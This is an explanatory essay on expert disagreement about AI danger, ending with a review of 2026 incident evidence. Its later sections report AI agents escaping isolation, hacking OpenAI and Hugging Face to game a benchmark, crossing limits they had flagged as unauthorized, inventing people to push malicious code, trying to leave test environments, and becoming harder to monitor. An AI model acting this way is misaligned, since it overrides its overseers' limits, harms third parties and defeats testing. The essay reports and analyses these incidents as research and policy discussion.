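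Different precedents fit different stages, and drug law is the closest one for releasing a model to the public. It supports having an outsider see test results before millions of people use something. But the FDA judges a drug as a treatment for a particular condition, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Drug law is therefore a better precedent for testing a model for a few specific dangers than for certifying it as safe in general.

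Asilomar fits the earlier stage, when developers train a model and use it internally. The biologists sorted experiments by risk, matched precautions to each level and postponed a few experiments. Some AI companies have copied this approach, and Anthropic loosely modeled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. AI differs in two major ways. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but the leading AI companies fund their own research, so a government would probably need a statute to get the same compliance. Biologists could also settle many of their doubts with experiments on bacteria, for example by checking whether a strain survived in the gut, while nobody has an equally direct test of whether a future model will be safe.

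In 2015 Grace listed further differences between Asilomar and AI safety work. Asilomar dealt with experiments that scientists were about to perform, while most work on AI safety concerned dangers at least fifteen years off. Eminent biologists had led the call for caution, while AI researchers rarely led such calls in their own field. Both differences have since shrunk. California's reporting rules cover models that companies sell today, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, now campaign for controls.

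The early internet remains a good comparison for ordinary applications, such as a program that drafts letters or sorts invoices. When these go wrong, the damage is usually local and fixable. But the bills before Congress on frontier models mostly address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Clinton administration was not making policy for risks like these when it left online shopping to the private sector.

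Opponents cannot rule out mandatory testing or even licensing on precedent alone, because Americans have lived with both for decades in medicine and nuclear power. They have a better case against a long general pause. The 1974 pause covered only certain experiments, lasted less than a year, and ended as soon as scientists had containment rules to replace it. The bans on human cloning have lasted much longer, but they prohibited something hardly anyone was trying to sell.

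## Why do some experts doubt that AI is dangerous?

People who doubt that AI is dangerous have different reasons. Some think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Others think it is possible but say nobody can estimate its probability well enough to base a law on it. Many accept that people will misuse AI but argue that each new model adds little to existing dangers. Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts governments from harm that AI is doing now.

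These doubts support different policies. A critic worried about present harms may want stricter laws than any the Senate considered in September 2026, while someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible may see no need for safety laws.

### Claims that catastrophe is very unlikely

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known researcher who dismisses the danger. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. His 2026 remark about "medieval obscurantism" suggests that he has not softened his view.

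One of LeCun's arguments is that LLMs can't carry out long plans reliably, because they write an answer one small piece of text at a time and each piece can introduce an error. Suppose each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover. An answer of *n* pieces then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 pieces has almost none. LeCun concludes that making LLMs larger won't produce human-level intelligence.

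The weak premise is that the model cannot recover from its errors. Current systems run their own code, notice errors and try again. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter skeptical about superintelligence, that there is growing evidence AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

LeCun also argues that AI can be designed to be safe. In a 2022 paper, he proposed a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the plan that best meets its objectives. Its designers would build in some of those objectives permanently, as guardrails the machine could not change. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he also argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, so a machine would lack it unless someone built it in.

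Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a machine needs no such urge. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards against this. They disagree about whether engineers can write safeguards without gaps that a capable planner would find. Even if LeCun is right, his argument offers little reassurance about the models on sale now, which don't have this design and which he thinks nobody can make fully safe.

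Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown, wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) in response to Anthropic employees who had warned that AI could kill billions of people. He wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. In his view, the AI companies avoid this problem by assuming that their models will design better models by themselves, an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

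In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses human intelligence. He argues that physical resources run out, that one slow step can hold up a whole research process, and that good ideas get harder to find. For example, chipmakers came to need about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as they had needed in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

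A simple model from growth economics shows what the dispute depends on. Let *A* be the capability of AI, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to *A*. Let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^(2 − β)

where *k* is a constant. If β is less than 1, each doubling of capability comes faster than the one before. If β equals 1, growth is steadily exponential, and if β is greater than 1, each doubling takes longer. Thorstad's examples suggest a high β. But estimates by the research group Epoch AI for several kinds of software fall on both sides of the threshold, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter.

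Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who expect an intelligence explosion. It is weaker against those who fear large numbers of AI systems that are about as capable as skilled people and can break into computers, because that danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

### AI as normal technology

The most influential skeptical account is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world a great deal, but over decades, because a new capability affects society only after companies build products from it and people change how they work.

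These experts have good historical evidence that new technologies take effect slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity, because factories benefited only after their owners redesigned them around it. AI has also spread more slowly than the headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

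Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about safety. They argue that organizations will let an AI system make important decisions only after it has worked well on less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would soon be shut down and redesigned. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could clarify it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. A speculative risk can still be important, and astronomers responded to YR4 by measuring it as fast as they could.

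Their preferred policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage whatever its source. They favor better cybersecurity, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licenses to build models and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download. They think such rules are hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies, and leave everyone exposed when the rules fail. Their argument opposes licensing but supports several of the lighter duties in the bills before Congress. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, observes that it is also compatible with laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

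Critics have disputed the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it normal. The essay concludes by urging the West to keep control of the technology, rather than by calling for caution. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out a related objection, that advanced AI, unlike electric motors, might speed up its own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each workplace. The review finds that current data fit either view, because people have adopted AI unusually fast but the economy as a whole shows little effect.

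The journalist Derek Thompson raised a different problem in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed with much of the economic argument but was more worried about safety, because even developers don't know in advance what their models will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in reply that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect gradual changes in employment, but it offers little protection against criminals. For that protection, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do.

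Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions that could prove them wrong, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people with good tools can already get most of the accuracy the data allow. AI systems have since become strong persuaders, but the prediction about persuasion is hard to test because researchers can't ethically persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

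In the same guide they wrote that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed. The OpenAI break-in of summer 2026 was a counterexample. That September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they think the incidents support their expectation that warning signs will come early, because the agents were bad at hiding what they did and caused little serious harm. They still oppose licensing, but they now want the law to make clear that companies are liable for their agents' actions, and they call for standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Their position therefore offers little support to anyone who wants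 no new rules.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Advocates of regulation often cite estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no such estimate has a sound basis. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a guess that reasonable people can reject.

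A forecaster's record doesn't help much in judging forecasts of rare events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who matches the first but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably who was better, because the two differ only on rare events. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so cautious forecasters have a reason to overestimate small probabilities.

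This is a strong argument against treating 10% or 0.1% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about data in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Counting the people AI has killed so far would probably produce a very low estimate of the risk from current AI, but the fear is about future systems.

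Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agrees that a single probability is a poor way to describe AI risk, and proposes using two numbers instead. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6, and the gap between the two numbers represents your ignorance.

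Lohn proposes that experts divide their judgment of AI risk into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says "25%" might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In both cases the evidence favors safety by three to one, but the first expert claims to know a lot, while the second has almost no evidence and thinks catastrophe entirely plausible. A government might reasonably respond to the first by preparing for the worst and to the second by paying for more research. Lohn's method can't supply the missing evidence, but it makes it much harder for experts to give a number without showing how little they know.

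### What the surveys found

The largest survey of AI researchers is now mostly of historical interest. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the Asilomar case study, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. The survey randomly varied the questions each person saw.

The wording of the questions made a large difference to the answers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. The median estimate of the danger was twice as high when the question mentioned human inability to control AI as when it was more general.

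The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had about 170 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds. The institute later brought together small groups of skeptics and worried experts, whose estimates differed by a factor of 250, according to Lohn.

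| Group | Question | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: published AI researchers | Chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | Mean of 16% |
| AI Impacts, 2023: published AI researchers | Chance that inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% | Mean of 19% |
| Tournament, 2022: AI experts | Chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
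| Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | Chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from near zero to 1% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. The rows aren't directly comparable, because "severe disempowerment" is a much broader outcome than extinction and the general AI Impacts questions had no deadline.

Surveys of this kind have a serious selection problem, because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer them, or may be tired of the subject and ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, since people often enter AI research because they believe it will change the world. They would give superforecasters more weight than AI experts. That advice looks weaker since 2025, when the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that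 both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did win one. This error doesn't show that their low estimate of extinction risk is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat that estimate as the neutral one.

More recent surveys have asked more about progress than about extinction. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general human-level AI. That supports LeCun and Newport, though the respondents answered before much of the recent progress. In the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of more than 300 experts, reported in late 2025,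 the median member expected that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car, close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

Surveys can show what experts believe and how much they disagree. These surveys are good evidence against the popular claims that experts agree AI will probably kill everyone and that only a few eccentrics take the possibility seriously. But a legislature can't use them to determine whether the real risk is 5% or 0.05%.

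### How much danger does one model add?

A chatbot that can explain how to make a poison poses little marginal risk if a search engine would have explained it just as well. In a 2024 paper on open models, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess marginal risk. The analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defenses handle it, and then looks for evidence of what the model adds. Finally, the analyst asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps.

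The US Commerce Department took the same approach in a 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

The argument is strongest for biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs more than information. They must also get materials and equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and governments can put obstacles at each of these steps without restricting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about hacking, where automated tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. They add that restricting a single company's model can't keep a capability out of circulation for long, because open models are only months behind the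 best closed ones.

The best reply is that if regulators compare each new model only with the models already available, each one may look harmless while the total danger keeps growing. Ten releases that each raise the chance of an attack by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6. Regulators can avoid this mistake by also comparing each model with what was available at a fixed date, such as the year before chatbots became common.

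Marginal risk can also change quickly. By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and called for urgent action. A few months' delay may also help a good deal if defenders use it to repair their systems. Marginal risk is still the right thing to measure, but it may not stay small. Somebody has to measure it again for each new generation of models, which is an argument for outside testing.

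### Extinction and present harms

Many critics of AI companies dislike the debate about extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls it a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears "completely hijacked" policy discussion in September 2026, as they seem to do at least once a year, and that talk of these fears misdirects public concern.

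The strongest form of this argument is that legislators have little time, and spending it on rogue superintelligence leaves less for biased hiring software, surveillance and fake sexual images, whose victims can be identified today. Talk of extinction also makes AI companies seem extraordinarily powerful, which may lead governments to rely on their advice.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in a 2025 paper. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This result counts against the premise that people can only worry about one thing at a time. The experiments didn't test how legislators divide their time, which matters most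 for regulation.

Whichever side is right about attention, the complaint is not an argument against regulation in general. Most people who make it want more rules on how companies use AI. A legislature can also choose measures that serve both purposes. For example, a duty to report incidents can cover a discriminatory benefits system as well as an escaped AI agent.

### Motives and testimony

Each side accuses the other of self-interest. AI companies can gain from alarm, because a product that might end the world sounds valuable to investors, and strict rules could keep smaller competitors out. They can also gain from reassurance, which helps them avoid rules and win over nervous customers. Individuals have interests too, since LeCun's company depends on the idea that rival systems are a dead end, and safety researchers depend on funding for safety. In *The men building AI want us to fear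 it*, published by the Indian news site Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suggest that AI leaders may have selfish reasons for wanting to slow down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't determine whether the claims are true.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Other researchers publicly shared his concerns. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He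 also judged current models to be low-risk, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that month.

Coxon and Hubinger are worth listening to because they have worked close to models and safety problems that outsiders see only in part. Coxon also gave up a job at a leading company, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. But sincere people can be wrong, and colleagues who share an office and a reading list may share the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. Hubinger's 10% has no firmer statistical basis than the survey estimates. His two judgments are compatible, because one is about current models and the other is about models that companies may build over the next ten years.

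## What do incidents and tests show about the danger?

People cite four kinds of evidence about AI's danger. Harm that has already happened is the strongest, and forecasts, such as Hubinger's 10%, are the weakest. Incidents that did no serious harm and the behavior of models in tests fall in between.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | That AI can contribute to a particular injury, and sometimes how often | It concerns past systems, and AI's share of the blame is often hard to prove |
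| Incidents without serious harm | That a dangerous behavior occurs outside a simulation, and that safeguards failed to stop it | The damage may have been small by luck, and companies find and disclose only some cases |
| Behavior in tests | What a model can do under known conditions and, with a control group, what it adds | Real conditions differ |
| Forecasts | What informed people expect | No similar past events to check them against |

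Only forecasts deal with catastrophe directly. Anyone who wants firmer evidence has to reason from smaller events to larger ones.

### Companion chatbots and other everyday harm

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. She also declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this lawsuit and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, filed a similar suit in August 2025 against OpenAI, which denied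 responsibility.

The Florida ruling establishes that a family can bring such a claim, but it doesn't prove that chatbots kill teenagers. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. By the group's count, just over half of 1,200 responses contained harmful material. The test shows that the safeguards were poor, but not that any child followed the advice.

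OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. Many would surely have been in danger without a chatbot, and it may have helped some. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT with 981 adults, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

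This evidence doesn't show how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. But chatbots have so many users that even a rare harm matters. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to UN News (2026), so a harm that affected one user in a million would affect about a thousand people.

Other everyday harms are easier to trace. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to the thief. The city later paid him $300,000. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 when an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues and followed their instructions to transfer the money.

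None of these harms requires superintelligence, so a person can think an AI catastrophe very unlikely and still accept some rules. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. A rule like this applies to a product, so it is compatible even with LeCun's distinction between research and products.

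### Biology experiments

No one has documented a biological attack that depended on AI, so the evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments. The most useful experiments compare a group given AI with a group given only the internet, because the difference in their results measures marginal risk.

Early experiments found little evidence of danger. In a 2024 study by RAND, a research organization, teams that planned a biological attack with a chatbot's help produced plans about as workable as those of teams without one. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by less than one point on a ten-point scale, a difference that could have been due to chance.

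Two newer studies, both published in February 2026, support different conclusions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested people without biology training on problems they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered without AI.

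*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week experiment in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted five tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

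This is the best evidence so far for Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that practical skill is hard to learn from text. But those percentages represent about nine people in all, too few to detect any but an enormous effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances.

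Together, the two studies suggest that by 2025 AI had become very good at answering biological questions but did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. They provide less evidence about trained biologists who lack one particular skill, who may be the more realistic danger. The models in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old, so the result might be different with current ones.

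### Claude Mythos and hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, citing a large improvement in its hacking ability. The organizations were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software through a program called Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in free use. Critics suspected the move was marketing.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic's announcement had praised together. An attacker needs the first to find a weakness in software and the second to exploit it, which means working out how to use the weakness to make a system do something forbidden.

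The jump in exploitation was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an error range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. The skeptics who had called the two models equal were relying on results from an early version of Mythos or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

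The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

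Most of these results come from benchmarks and simulations. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a marked improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. On one simulated network, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. But the networks had no security staff trying to stop the intruder. Quinn, reporting on the tests for the technology site Digit, noted that AISI could not tell whether Mythos would be able to attack well-defended systems.

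Skeptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a cyber catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos, which was better at exploitation and which defenders received first.

Criminals and governments were using weaker models for real attacks before Mythos appeared. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The report describes harm that has already happened, though Anthropic has an interest in how people see its product and its vigilance.

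### The agent incidents of 2026

Three months after AISI's tests did not settle the question, AI agents broke into a real company's systems without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, mainly an internal research model that it did not plan to release. To measure their full ability, it ran them without many of the safeguards on its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the break-in.

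The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared what they learned, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

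The agents did all this to cheat on a test. The benchmark contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most agents already had the required answer but kept going because they wrongly expected the grading to require more, and the intrusion gained them nothing.

The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to blame everything on confusion. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over the same problem, then continued after a different agent gave it the go-ahead. Others refused to take part and called the activity unethical. Some agents therefore respected the limit while others noted it and crossed it anyway, even though they all had the same training.

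Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, and that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack. OpenAI later calculated that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. The model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when researchers gave it the instructions and software used with the public ChatGPT.

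These facts support two readings. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI agreed that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But it was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability.

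Tucker and colleagues are right that better management would probably have stopped this incident. But the danger would remain, because even a company with good safeguards would depend on them to stop agents that look for ways around them. Their reading also supports holding companies responsible, so it isn't a case against regulation.

A second incident makes it harder to blame one careless company. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

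In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it into accepting the change. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and mistakes in the instructions made some runs look impossible to solve honestly. The agents may also have treated the events as fiction, at least some of the time. Some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind, so ten runs in 122 should not be read as a rate of misbehavior. The incident shows that the behavior is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

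Larger numbers appeared in the autumn, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken problematic steps. This total needs even more care because some cases came from tests designed to provoke such behavior, some were failed attempts, and most had done no known harm. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small percentage of problematic runs produces an alarming total. For example, in an experiment where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could solve the task only by leaving its test environment, it tried to leave in 1.5% of runs.

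OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) cites over 300 July reports of AI systems escaping control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, nearly twice as many as in June. The Hugging Face story also broke in July, so some of the increase may reflect people looking harder.

Some cases were harmful. Mills also reports that OpenAI agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face case the most severe it had found.

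OpenAI paused some training after the break-in, and in September it paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its main technical remedy is to monitor more closely what models write as they reason. That may not keep working. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI researchers and outside experts had warned that Astra, the company's next model, was harder to monitor than the one before.

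### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest check on this evidence. More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio write it, with the backing of over 30 countries. Its second edition came out in February 2026, before Mythos and the summer's incidents.

The report had already become more definite about hacking. *5 Takes on Mythos*, by foxphilip, points out that the 2025 edition treated the risk as largely hypothetical, while the new one described real attacks in which AI did part of the work. When asked that month what had changed between the editions, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

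The report said that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons. This is compatible with the laboratory trial, since failing to rule out a danger is different from finding one. The report also found early and mixed evidence about companion chatbots' effects on loneliness and dependence.

The report was more reassuring about loss of control. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control in a lasting way, although they were improving in relevant areas, and it noted that experts disagreed deeply about the future. It also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, which could make them look safer in tests than they were.

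The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against that judgment but doesn't overturn it. The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. For about eleven days in July, OpenAI did not constrain its agents because it didn't know what they were doing. It stopped them once it knew. The failure was brief and local, far from the permanent loss of control discussed in the report.

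The UN panel drew a similarly limited conclusion. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It says only that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio also co-chairs the panel.

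### The doubters' claims

These incidents weaken LeCun's arguments most. He argued that language models cannot carry out long plans reliably, but these agents sustained an intrusion for days, correcting their mistakes and picking up one another's work. The agents at OpenAI acquired administrator access and other people's credentials because these seemed useful for passing a test, as Russell's reply to LeCun would predict, and they didn't need a built-in urge to dominate. LeCun also said that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards, but he didn't allow for capable engineers who remove them on purpose to take a measurement.

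The evidence also weakens the claim that each new model adds little to existing dangers, at least for hacking. The claim has held up better in biology, where the one large trial in a real laboratory found that models gave novices no clear benefit, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one.

Several doubts about the danger remain, because nothing that happened in 2026 shows that AI will improve itself into superintelligence or provides a sound way to calculate the probability of extinction. The summer's events did not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using such probabilities in policy, and the UN panel's refusal to give one is consistent with that objection.

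Some of the evidence favors people who doubt the danger. As Kapoor and Narayanan expected, warnings came while the damage was still small, and ordinary precautions stopped the worst of what agents tried at AISI. But OpenAI had such warnings in May and June and did not act on them in time.

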